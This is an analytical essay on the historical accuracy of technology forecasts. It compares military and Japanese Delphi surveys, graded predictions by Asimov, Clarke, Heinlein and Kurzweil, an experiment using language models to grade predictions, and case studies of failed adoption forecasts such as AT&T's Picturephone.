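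Fye also found that quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts, but that a larger number of the events predicted by experts had happened at some point. Fye concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

This is plausible, because a specialist may know that a device is possible without knowing how long the engineering will take. However, Mullins's later figures are evidence against it. With outliers removed, 52 of the 78 quantitative-trend forecasts had come true at some date, compared with 19 of the 58 expert forecasts. The experts were worse at predicting whether something would happen, as well as when. That may reflect the ambitions of the 1964 panels more than the ability of experts in general, but Fye's conclusion still has little support outside its own sample.

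### Military forecasts for 2020

The highest scores come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, took forecasts, mostly for 2020, from five sources dating from 1991 to 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, the findings of an Army project and a novel by an intelligence officer. From these they drew 81 statements about ground warfare. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

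Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full marks if any technologically developed country had a working system that had passed its tests, offered one for sale, or used one, even experimentally. They didn't count how many armies had bought it, because armies often wait for a war before they field a new weapon. The scores therefore measure almost only how well the forecasts predicted technical capability.

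The average mark was 0.76. If every statement with a mark of at least 0.5 counts as right, 81% were right. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of statements pointed to a promising area of research. This hardly measures accuracy, since a forecast of a weapon that does not yet exist can pass if people are making progress towards it.

Even the 0.76 is difficult to interpret without a baseline. Some of the forecasts were not very daring. One, dated 1999, was that a drone would carry a laser designator, and US forces fitted one to a Predator drone that same year. The forecasters also contradicted one another. Two expected combat aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while a third expected no laser weapons on air or ground platforms. An average over all five sources does not show how well a planner in 2000 would have chosen between them. A more serious gap, which Kott and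 Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count the important technologies that all the forecasters missed.

They compare their result with a thirty-year Delphi study of mental health care, in which 13 of 18 predictions (72%) were right. Each prediction was that something would or would not happen, so guessing by coin flip would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty. The result is some evidence of skill, but the sample is very small.

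### Japan's national surveys

Japan has by far the longest record of organised long-range forecasting. Its government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. *第12回科学技術予測調査* (Kurogi, 2025) describes the twelfth. In each of the first five surveys, 1,300 to 2,500 experts estimated when hundreds of developments would happen over roughly the next thirty years.

NISTEP, the government institute that now runs the series, published the first check of the 1971 forecasts in *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*. It covered 530 of the 644 topics and found that 64% had come true at least in part. The sample seems slightly biased towards success, because it included topics forecast for after 1991 only if they had already come true. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes a check at the end of 2009 that put the figure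 for the first five surveys at around 70%. The assessors did not compare forecast dates with actual dates, so a topic forecast for 1980 would count as a success even if it came true in 2005.

Institute for Future Engineering's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of the surveys' success rates, separates full from partial successes about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
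|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

In the fifth survey, 68% of topics count as realised if partial successes are included, and 10% if they are not. Most of the topics were due by the time of the check, since the experts had expected about 80% of them between 2001 and 2010. The label "partly realised" could also be generous. In 2009 the assessors applied it to artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, and to an explanation of how thought relates to the activity of neurons.

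The share of full successes fell with every survey, but the experts did not necessarily get worse, because the mix of topics also changed. Later surveys had more topics about widespread use, which the Institute for Future Engineering notes depend on social conditions, are hard to judge, and often end up as "partly realised". Near-term forecasts, which are easier, fell from about a quarter of the first survey to less than 2% of the fifth. A newer check by the Institute for Future Engineering (2023) also covers the sixth and seventh surveys, and includes a search for published evidence behind each topic first marked as fully or partly realised.

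Yokoo gives examples of forecasts that were too optimistic and others that were too cautious. In 1977 the experts expected doctors to be able to prevent cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. The fifth survey moved the date to 2007 or 2011, and the ninth moved it to 2023. In the sixth survey, the experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but shortly after they answered, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which hides the answers of the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

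### Why the scores cannot be ranked

These results measure different things, so ranking them would not show that military forecasters are twice as good as everyone else.

| Evaluation | What counts as right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | Marks from 0 to 1 for a working system | Average of 0.76 |
| Yokoo | Full or partial success at any date before the check | About 70% |
| Albright | Average grade of "Okay" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
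| Mullins, technology only | Event within 30% of the horizon on either side | 37% |

The same forecast could pass in one study and fail in another. Suppose someone in 1990 forecast a device for 2020, and engineers had it working in 2005. Kott and Perconti's assessors would give the forecast full marks, but Mullins would mark it wrong because 2005 falls outside his window of 2011 to 2029. If instead, by 2020, the device did only half of what the forecaster had described, Kott and Perconti's assessors would give the forecast 0.5, and the Japanese total would include it as a success. Albright's judges would probably rate it "Not Yet", which counts as a failure.

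The forecasts also differed in difficulty and clarity. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to assess, while Albright's judges graded all hundred items, however vague. Even a single book's score depends on the method. Albright's panel gave *The Year 2000* about 45%, while Mullins gave it 38% based on 32 of its forecasts, some of them about population and the labour force.

### Computers and communications

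Comparing subjects within one study is safer than comparing studies, because the same judges apply the same rules to every subject. In these comparisons, forecasts about information technology generally did better than the rest. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. Fye found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Japan's forecasts about information technology had a high share of full successes, while those about transport and energy did badly.

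Albright's explanation is that computing and communications were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, and anyone could extend those trends. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends today. It is hard to know which ones will last. The speed of passenger aircraft had also risen for decades by 1967, but extending that trend to 2000 would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

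Even in information technology, the experts often foresaw a service but not the system that would provide it. According to Yokoo, the Japanese panel of 1971 expected a worldwide network for booking transport and hotels by 1980. Later panels described online shopping and electronic libraries, but none mentioned the internet. In 1992 the experts expected ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to link almost every country by 2004. The assessors marked that forecast as unrealised because another technology had taken ISDN's place.

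## How accurate were well-known futurists?

Individual futurists have left a large record of predictions in their books and talks. In 2022, two writers examined parts of that record and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. The economist Tyler Cowen gave a common reply to such claims, asking how good past thinkers were at predicting the future if we don't select the ones who became famous for being right. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, answered that their record was perhaps mediocre but not hopeless. A few months later, the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed a different group of futurists in an essay and found that all of them had done badly. The most accurate was right about 10% of the time.

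### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted to assess people who had thought reasonably hard about future technology but were not famous for their forecasts. He chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked Arb, a research group, to grade the predictions in their nonfiction, which was not the work that had made them famous. The sample may still favor accurate forecasters, because a novelist whose imagined futures soon looked silly was probably less likely to stay famous.

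The researchers collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. They searched these for predictions with software and by hand, and dropped any unrelated to technology. Most had no clear date, so the researchers usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Graders then marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it.

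Karnofsky counted only predictions made at least thirty years ahead, and left the ambiguous ones out of his percentages. By that count, Asimov got 23 of 52 right, or 44%. Including his 14 ambiguous predictions would lower his score to 35% (23 of 66) if they all counted as misses, or raise it to 56% (37 of 66) if they all counted as hits.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Ambiguous as misses | Ambiguous as hits |
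|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Heinlein comes last under every rule, but the order of the other two depends on the choice.

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most, with predictions that seemed to him detailed and far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be "in the works". He also predicted that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, but he expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let someone do business from Bali as well as from London, but he also expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Some of Heinlein's hits were safe predictions, such as that there would be no time travel.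 He was also bound to be right about the common cold, because he predicted in one place that medicine would conquer it and in another that people would still be looking for a cure.

These examples matter because the study has no baseline. Karnofsky admits this and says that readers have to judge for themselves how hard the predictions were. The difficulty ratings are less helpful than they might seem, because predictions rated difficult (4 or 5) didn't consistently fail more often than easier ones. They did for Heinlein, who got only 1 of 17 difficult predictions right. But Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, compared with 13 of 31 easier ones, and Clarke got 14 of 24 difficult predictions right, compared with 115 of 253 easier ones.

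Arb's difficulty scale seems to measure how original an idea was more than how likely it was to happen. In the data sheet for Clarke, the graders gave hormone therapy against death a difficulty of 1 and the flying car a 2, presumably because both ideas were already familiar, but neither came true. Asimov and Clarke still got about half of their original ideas right, which is respectable, but there were only 45 such ideas between them, and the graders knew what had happened when they rated them.

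Many of the sheet's verdicts are also debatable. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke wrote in one sentence that robots would take on a string of better jobs. The graders split this into separate predictions, marking undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and nuclear inspectors right, and companions wrong. Their evidence for the crime fighters included a news story about Dallas police killing a suspect with a bomb-disposal robot. They also marked Clarke right for saying that we should start worrying about the values of military robots, though they noted that this was "almost too vague to mean anything".

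The invented dates can also distort the grades. Clarke wrote around 1960 that surgeons would certainly operate "a world away from their patients" one day. He gave no year, so the forecast got a deadline of 1997, based on his average horizon. The graders marked it wrong, noting that such operations were "rare and dodgy". In 2001, four years after the deadline, a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. In the same book, Clarke wrote that we "may one day" have machines that build solid objects layer by layer. The graders took this as a prediction of 3D printing and marked it right.

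Some of the doubtful calls went against the writers. Clarke expected large-scale fish farming to help feed a growing population by 2019, and the graders marked this wrong, although farms by then supplied about half of the fish people ate. The researchers invited corrections and paid for those they accepted. Heinlein had forecast that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and they changed the grade for this from right to ambiguous after a reader objected.

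### Luu's futurists

Luu also wanted to avoid selecting forecasters for their success, so he took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old enough to grade. He couldn't properly score several people on the list. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt were mostly too vague, and most of Jacque Fresco's and Gerard O'Neill's predictions are about times too far in the future. For contrast, he added some people not on the list whom he remembered as good predictors, including Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon.

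| Predictor | What Luu graded | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon | 79 predictions, from the opening of *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Steve Yegge | Nine predictions from 2004 | 50% |

Luu read predictions strictly as written. A sentence that joined two claims with "and" counted as correct only if both were true. He did not score statements that something "may" happen, since nothing could prove them wrong.

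Luu thought the poor predictors shared several habits. They applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew most of those subjects only superficially, and rarely examined their own failures. Many assumed that exponential growth would continue, and exaggerated how fast it was. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. By Luu's figures, it was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to become cheaper, but concluded that most households in rich countries would have several phone numbers by 2005.

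According to Luu, the good predictors knew their subjects in depth and were hard on themselves. When readers discussed his earlier review of Yegge's predictions, Yegge said they had scored him too generously. Luu also admired internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, in which executives who understood the technology in detail saw that the web browser could become a more important platform than any operating system.

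This explanation has much weaker support than the low scores do. Luu admits that choosing the better predictors from memory introduces "quite a few potential biases". He may have remembered the experts who turned out right and forgotten equally knowledgeable ones who turned out wrong. He thinks this is unlikely in Yegge's case, because Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. But Yegge mostly predicted five to ten years ahead, while many of the predictions Luu took from Kaku's book were for 2020, more than twenty years after it was published. The Microsoft memos lacked the dates needed to score them. The economist Bryan Caplan, another predictor Luu counts as successful, won all 23 of his settled bets largely by betting against other people's unlikely claims, a method that would rarely predict a major change.

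Luu himself mentions a counterexample in Steve Ballmer, who as head of Microsoft had information as good as his predecessors had, but said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning significant market share. Wise's study of American predictions from 1890 to 1940 found that expertise in the subject was unrelated to accuracy. Deep knowledge may well help, but Luu's group is too small and hand-picked to establish that.

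Luu also thought the grading of the three science fiction writers was too generous. He counts near misses as misses, which would put Asimov's score between 35% and 44%, depending on how many of Asimov's 14 ambiguous cases were near misses. He would also have thrown out or reversed some of the hits. One of them consists entirely of questions, such as whether the public would lose interest in sport if computers made the results more predictable. But Luu accepts that all three writers would still score well above the futurists he graded. The two studies disagree partly because they used different standards and partly because they graded different people.

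### Grading Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are the best test of the grading standards, because several people have graded them. He is known for his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that the price, performance and capacity of information technologies improve along predictable exponential curves. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, a figure his admirers often repeat.

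Earlier that year, Kurzweil had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and put 102 of them (94%) in the top two groups, according to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* in IEEE Spectrum.

Volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions much less favorably. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked people to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the ratings from nine volunteers, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through another website, the figures were 30% and 57%. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. About a quarter of those ratings were true or weakly true, and 52% were false, not counting weakly false.

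| Grader | Predictions for | Number | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | Entirely or "essentially" correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | Entirely or "essentially" correct | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | True or weakly true | About 24% |
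| Luu | Mostly 2009 to 2019 | 59 | True as written | 7% |

Some of this spread comes from grading different lists of predictions. Kurzweil's 147 predictions all looked about ten years ahead. Luu graded a different set, from a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%. Many of those were for 2019, and the volunteers also found Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 much less accurate than those for 2009.

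More of the disagreement comes from how Kurzweil and Luu read ordinary words, in this case whether a prediction meant that a technology would exist or that it would be widely used. Kurzweil had predicted displays that would project images directly onto the eyes. He marked himself right because companies and the US Army had such displays, and pointed out that he had never said they would be common. Luu marked a similar prediction about displays in eyeglasses wrong. Pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999, so Luu reasoned that a forecast of the future must have meant more than limited uses like that.

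Kurzweil did predict how common some technologies would be, and he interpreted those predictions generously too. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" by 2009, and he argued that they were, on the grounds that manufacturers used them for most image sensors. IEEE Spectrum cited a market survey's forecast that such chips would make up only about 6% of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015.

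Kurzweil was also flexible about dates. Because the book gave its predictions by decade, he called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not yet come true but he expected it to within a few years. Some leeway is not unreasonable, and Mullins's 30% rule would also have allowed a three-year error on a ten-year forecast, but Mullins waited for the event to happen before counting the forecast as correct.

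How a forecast is divided into statements can change its score even when everyone agrees about the facts. A commenter on Armstrong's results cited Kurzweil's forecast that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain conventional. If this is counted as two statements, the first is wrong and the second is right, so a failed prediction about roads scores 50%. Luu's strict reading can instead be unfairly harsh. Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked the whole prediction wrong because genetic algorithms were not widely used, even though neural nets were, which few people would have expected in 1999.

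Luu also objects to how Armstrong combined the volunteers' ratings for 2019. Armstrong pooled all 3,078, and 12% were "true". Luu prefers to average the ratings for each statement and round to the nearest grade. By that method, only three of the 105 statements (3%) come out as true, and he accuses Karnofsky of relying on a misleading figure. But averaging pulls scores towards the middle. If twenty volunteers rate a statement true and ten can't decide, it comes out as weakly true. Averaging also reduces the share rated false, to 32 statements (30%), compared with 52% of the pooled ratings. So Luu's 3% doesn't show that the volunteers thought worse of Kurzweil than Armstrong had reported.

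Kurzweil complains that critics in such exercises pick out his misses, misread his wording or don't know what technology already exists. That might explain some of the gap, but probably not a fall from 86% to 42%. People who grade their own forecasts tend to score well. The futurist Andy Hines writes in *More on technological forecasting accuracy* that he found Kurzweil's verdicts essentially sound. Hines also reports marking 66% of his own 1990s forecasts for 2025 correct and another 22% "essentially correct".

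By the volunteers' grades, which seem the fairest available, Kurzweil got somewhat under half of his ten-year predictions right and about a quarter of his twenty-year ones. Karnofsky calls this "mediocre" to "fine", and thinks Kurzweil may turn out to have been right but early. Regrading his predictions for 2019 in 2029 would not alone settle that, because many of them describe inventions that will probably exist eventually, so the score is likely to rise even if his sense of timing was poor.

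### From old futurists to forecasts about AI

Karnofsky was defending recent forecasts about AI. He argues that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein mostly made casual guesses, whereas the AI forecasts draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers, reports that took thousands of hours, and forecasters who have trained themselves in calibration. If casual guesses came true nearly half the time, he reasons, more careful ones should do at least as well. Asimov got about half of his hard predictions right, while Karnofsky considers Heinlein's close to worthless. He thinks that even someone who can't tell which of the two the AI forecasts resemble has good enough reason to take seriously the idea that this could be the most important century.

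The record gives little sign that putting more effort into forecasts made them more accurate. Kahn and Wiener were professionals backed by an institute, and their 45% is about the same as Asimov's and Clarke's scores. The RAND panels of 1964 answered four rounds of questionnaires and scored 16% under Mullins's rules. The subjects and the grading differed, so these scores don't prove that effort is useless. Luu also thinks that stating probabilities improves a forecast only if they come from a real understanding of the subject, and that otherwise they just make a guess look rigorous.

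Karnofsky's fallback argument is stronger because it requires only a reasonable chance that today's forecasts are as good as Asimov's. A forecast that AI will transform the world within decades most resembles the difficult predictions, of which Asimov got 48% right and Heinlein 6%. Someone who thought the two comparisons equally apt would expect about 27% of such forecasts to come true, which is high enough to take seriously. But we can't tell from three writers' records whether the two are equally apt, and anyone who thinks Heinlein is the better match would put the figure closer to 6%.

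Someone who reads that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year needs to know how often such 50% forecasts come true, and neither study measured that. Karnofsky chose not to have the researchers estimate how confident the three writers had been, because he reasonably regards overconfidence as a separate failing from having nothing useful to say. His evidence gives some reason to think that some people can say something useful about technology thirty years ahead. Luu's gives a reason to distrust people who extrapolate one trend to every part of life, especially if they have never reviewed their own failed predictions.

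### Grading by language model

The study of the three writers took about eight weeks, which is one reason there are so few like it. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage tested whether language models could do part of the work. He gave a newspaper article by Asimov to two OpenAI models released in 2024, GPT-4o and o1, and asked them to extract the predictions about technology and score them on the scale the human graders had used.

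The humans had found 14 predictions in the article. In a typical run, the model found ten of these and gave seven of them the same score as the humans did. It missed predictions about falling fertility, perhaps because it did not classify them as technological, and seems to have merged some of the predictions about space. GPT-4o was erratic, finding from 6 to 17 predictions in the same text, while o1 found 12 to 17. Newer models would probably be more consistent.

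The models generally graded Asimov's predictions more harshly than the humans had, and Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer together. He expected more examples to raise agreement to about 90%. But a model that matches the human graders more closely will also repeat their questionable decisions, such as accepting "may one day" as a prediction. Having a model grade the same list under several rules might be more useful, since it would show how much the score depends on the rule.

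Even if forecasts were easier to grade, people would still be tempted to choose whom to grade based on the result they expect. Sage's *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* asked readers for suggestions. One replied that they could name Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry's claims, but only because they disagreed with him about AI progress and thought he would look bad.

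## Why do forecasters miss what people will adopt?

Forecasts of what people will do with a technology seem to fail more often than forecasts of what engineers will be able to build. Wise's results pointed this way, and in the 2014 post that opened the discussion in *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser came to a similar view of futurists in general. He wrote that educated opinion had nearly always underestimated what would become feasible, and that futurists had judged this much better, though they often expected things too soon. But he found that they had shown little ability to predict a technology's long-term social consequences, or which working inventions would make commercial sense or become popular.

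Muehlhauser described these as impressions, and said that a systematic survey would be better but expensive. One of his rules also favours the futurists, because it could give them credit for machines that nobody has built. Where nobody had yet shown whether a technology was possible, he looked at whether informed opinion had moved towards the people who predicted it.

### The science fiction writers' predictions, split in two

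The grades for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein allow a rough check. The graders recorded whether each prediction was purely about what technology could do, or about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all the predictions and for the purely technological ones. Asimov got 23 right and 29 wrong overall, including 11 right and 4 wrong on purely technological predictions. Subtracting these leaves 12 right and 25 wrong on predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

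| Author | Pure technology | Hit rate | Economy and culture | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 | 73% | 12 of 37 | 32% |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 | 51% | 44 of 110 | 40% |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 | 41% | 5 of 26 | 19% |
| All three | 110 of 216 | 51% | 61 of 173 | 35% |

All three writers did better on pure technology. The table leaves out ambiguous predictions, but the gap remains for each writer whether those predictions all count as hits or all as misses.

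The samples are small, though. If a writer were equally good at both kinds of prediction, a gap as large as Asimov's would appear by chance about one time in a hundred, and a gap as large as Clarke's or Heinlein's a little under one time in ten. The two kinds of prediction may also differ in difficulty. Many of Clarke's technological predictions concern the details of rocketry, which he knew well. It is also easier to check that a device exists than that society has changed as a writer described, so the graders may have been more willing to mark predictions about devices correct.

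Scientific American blames some of the misses in Asimov's 1964 forecast for 2014 on a lack of will, desire or courage rather than on technology. One example is his large desert solar power stations, which arrived slowly because of economic and political obstacles. That explanation is a little too simple, since solar panels were also very expensive until the 2010s. Price depends partly on engineering, so capability and adoption are harder to separate than they appear in the table.

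### Forecasts of demand for new media

Companies have tried to forecast adoption in numbers because they need to know how much to build. *When Media Are New* (Carey and Elton, 2010) collects many such forecasts for communication products.

| Product and date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones, early 1980s | 900,000 subscribers by 2000 | 106 million in the United States alone |
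| Satellite television, 1983 | 1.8 million US households by 1985 | None |
| Videotex, early to mid-1980s | About 9 million US households by 1990 (median of six forecasts) | About 1 million |
| Phones with screens for going online, 1995 | 50 to 60% of US households by 2005 | None |
| Satellite phones, 1998 | 30 million subscribers by 2006 | About half a million |

Videotex sent pages of text and graphics over telephone lines to home screens. The consulting firm McKinsey reportedly made the mobile phone forecast for AT&T, the American telephone company. AT&T then left the mobile phone business, and paid about $16 billion to re-enter it roughly a decade later.

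These examples aren't a random sample, and several cover less than ten years, which makes their errors more striking. Carey and Elton judge that most forecasts for new media were too high and that a few were far too low. They know of no published forecast that a new product would fail, although by one estimate more than 90% of new consumer products do.

### Cheaper alternatives, incomes and the law

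A new product has to be worth its price compared with what people already use, which may improve while the new product is being developed. Satellite phone companies had to settle their designs at least three years before launch, and a satellite might not make money until 10 to 12 years after it reached orbit. The companies therefore had to predict demand up to 15 years ahead. By the time their service was ready, ordinary mobile networks served most of the customers they had hoped for.

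Households also have to be able to afford a new technology. Carey and Elton express the prices of American consumer electronics in weeks of average household income. Early black-and-white televisions, colour televisions and video recorders each cost about six weeks' income. The prices of radios, black-and-white televisions and colour televisions had each fallen to 1.8 or 1.9 weeks' income by the time half of households owned one. A forecaster who knew in 1950 that colour television worked would still have needed to predict manufacturing costs and wages to say when most families would own a set.

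Supersonic airliners had trouble with both costs and the law. In the 1960s the makers of Concorde, the British and French airliner, forecast a market of about 350 aircraft. They were right that it could carry passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound, which it did from the 1970s until 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. Concorde burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and oil prices rose sharply before it began service. In 1973 the United States also banned supersonic civil flights over land because of the sonic boom, which ruled out most of the routes an American airline might have wanted.

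A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* attributes the failure of supersonic airliners, like that of airships, to technical details such as drag, which are hard to foresee. Such details may explain the airliners' fuel costs, but the ban on supersonic flight over land depended on how much noise people on the ground would tolerate.

Liability can also keep a working machine off the market. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. It started again only after Congress limited manufacturers' liability in 1994. Someone in 1970 who expected most families to own a plane would have needed to forecast jury decisions as well as engine prices.

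### The Picturephone

AT&T's Picturephone had most of these problems. The company showed a videophone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened public booths in three cities, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27. In 1970 it launched a model for offices and homes in Pittsburgh. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, AT&T officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Carey and Elton give the last figure as two million by 1985. NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* quotes AT&T as predicting, more cautiously, "perhaps one million sets in use" by 1980.

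A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephones. The number in Chicago peaked at 453 in early 1973, and AT&T stopped trying to sell the service nationwide that year.

The price is an obvious explanation. Equipment and service cost $160 a month, more than a fifth of the median American household's income, before per-minute charges. The picture used about 300 times as much bandwidth as the voice, and each set needed three pairs of wires instead of one, with an amplifier every mile.

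A telephone becomes more useful as more people have one, which economists call a network effect. With 33 telephones in Pittsburgh and no long-distance service, a subscriber could call at most 32 others. Few people had reason to buy a telephone until many others had. Forecasters who assume steady growth from the first few buyers can miss this problem.

A. Michael Noll, who had done market research at AT&T, argued in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that price and technology had little to do with the failure of video calling. He thought most people had little need to see the person they were talking to. When he asked lecture audiences who would like to see the other person on a call, some hands went up. Hardly any went up when he asked who would like to be seen. He also thought that video spoiled the intimacy of a telephone call, and that callers disliked having to stay in front of the camera.

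*Our love affair with the videophone* summarises a 2004 analysis by Steve Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs. They agreed that the Picturephone met no consumer need, but they also blamed its cost, a weak economy and the lack of other users for its failure.

By 2020 hundreds of millions of people were making video calls, which counts against Noll's stronger claim. If people had disliked being seen on calls as much as he thought, making video calls cheap would not have helped much. *Prospects for video telephony*, a reply to Noll, argued that he overstated the failure and that people at home would mainly use video for routine social calls, a good forecast of how grandparents would use FaceTime. By 2020 people had bought phones and laptops with cameras, screens and internet connections for other reasons, so a video call needed no special equipment and often cost nothing extra.

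Noll may still have been right about many business calls, where people often leave their cameras off. The Picturephone's failure at $160 a month doesn't show how many people would have wanted it at $10. AT&T's forecast was badly wrong for 1980, but the demand the company expected eventually appeared, in a form that made little money for telephone companies.

### Why companies produced such optimistic forecasts

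Noll also wrote that once senior managers are committed to a product, market research "will be distorted" to show only the positive findings. By his account, AT&T's own studies had shown that customers did not want the Picturephone, and that businesses mostly wanted to send documents and graphics, which the fax machine later let them do.

Carey and Elton found the same pressures elsewhere. The people promoting a new product usually commission the forecasts and use them to win over directors, investors and journalists. Carey and Elton know of several cases in which a sponsor suppressed a study because its forecast was too low. Consultants also have a reason to make dramatic forecasts, which get their names into the newspapers. By the time a forecast can be checked, the people responsible for it have often changed jobs or retired.

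Asking the public about something they have never used is also difficult. In one early telephone survey about high-definition television, some people thought the interviewer was asking whether they would like a new set with a good picture, and said yes. In the early 1980s, researchers showed theatre audiences a simulation of banking and shopping from home. The audiences responded extremely positively, and several large companies launched services that the public then ignored. A long trial in people's homes gives better answers, but it can cost millions of dollars and delay a launch by six months or more.

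Even an unbiased forecaster has to decide how to account for the chance of failure. Carey and Elton imagine a product with an 80% chance of success, which will sell 100 units if it succeeds and none if it fails. The average outcome is 80 units, which is not one of the possible results. A forecast of 100 ignores the chance of failure, but a forecast of 80 will be too low if the product succeeds. Carey and Elton suggest estimating whether and when a product will take off separately from how much it will sell after that.

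A company's decision to launch a product is also weak evidence that people will adopt it. If success would be worth ten times the cost of failure, launching can make sense with only a little more than a 10% chance of success.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Electric motors spread slowly through American factories mainly because everything else had to change with them. Sales pressure can't explain the delay, since the motors worked and eventually became standard.

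*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam-powered factory worked. One engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of where the next stage of the work was done.

Factories first used electric motors in about 1883, usually to turn the same shafts. In the 1890s some owners began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement called group drive. A few gave every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn said he was "perfectly confident" that unit drive would "soon be adopted for even very small machines".

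Dunn was right about where factories were heading, but "soon" was too optimistic. Group drive was still common through the First World War, and an engineer was defending it in print as late as 1926. One shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962. Devine's figures for the share of factory machinery's driving capacity that came from electric motors, with one for 1919 from David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, show how long the larger change took:

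| Year | Electric share |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | About 78% |

Homes were also slow to adopt electric light. Only 3% of American homes had it in 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, according to the economist Paul David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer", which Pethokoukis (2023) cites in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*.

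According to David, factories held off because it did not pay to replace buildings and equipment that still worked. Unit drive was also expensive to install. Each motor had to be powerful enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory could need five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. The energy savings were too small to justify the expense, since fuel for electricity was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product.

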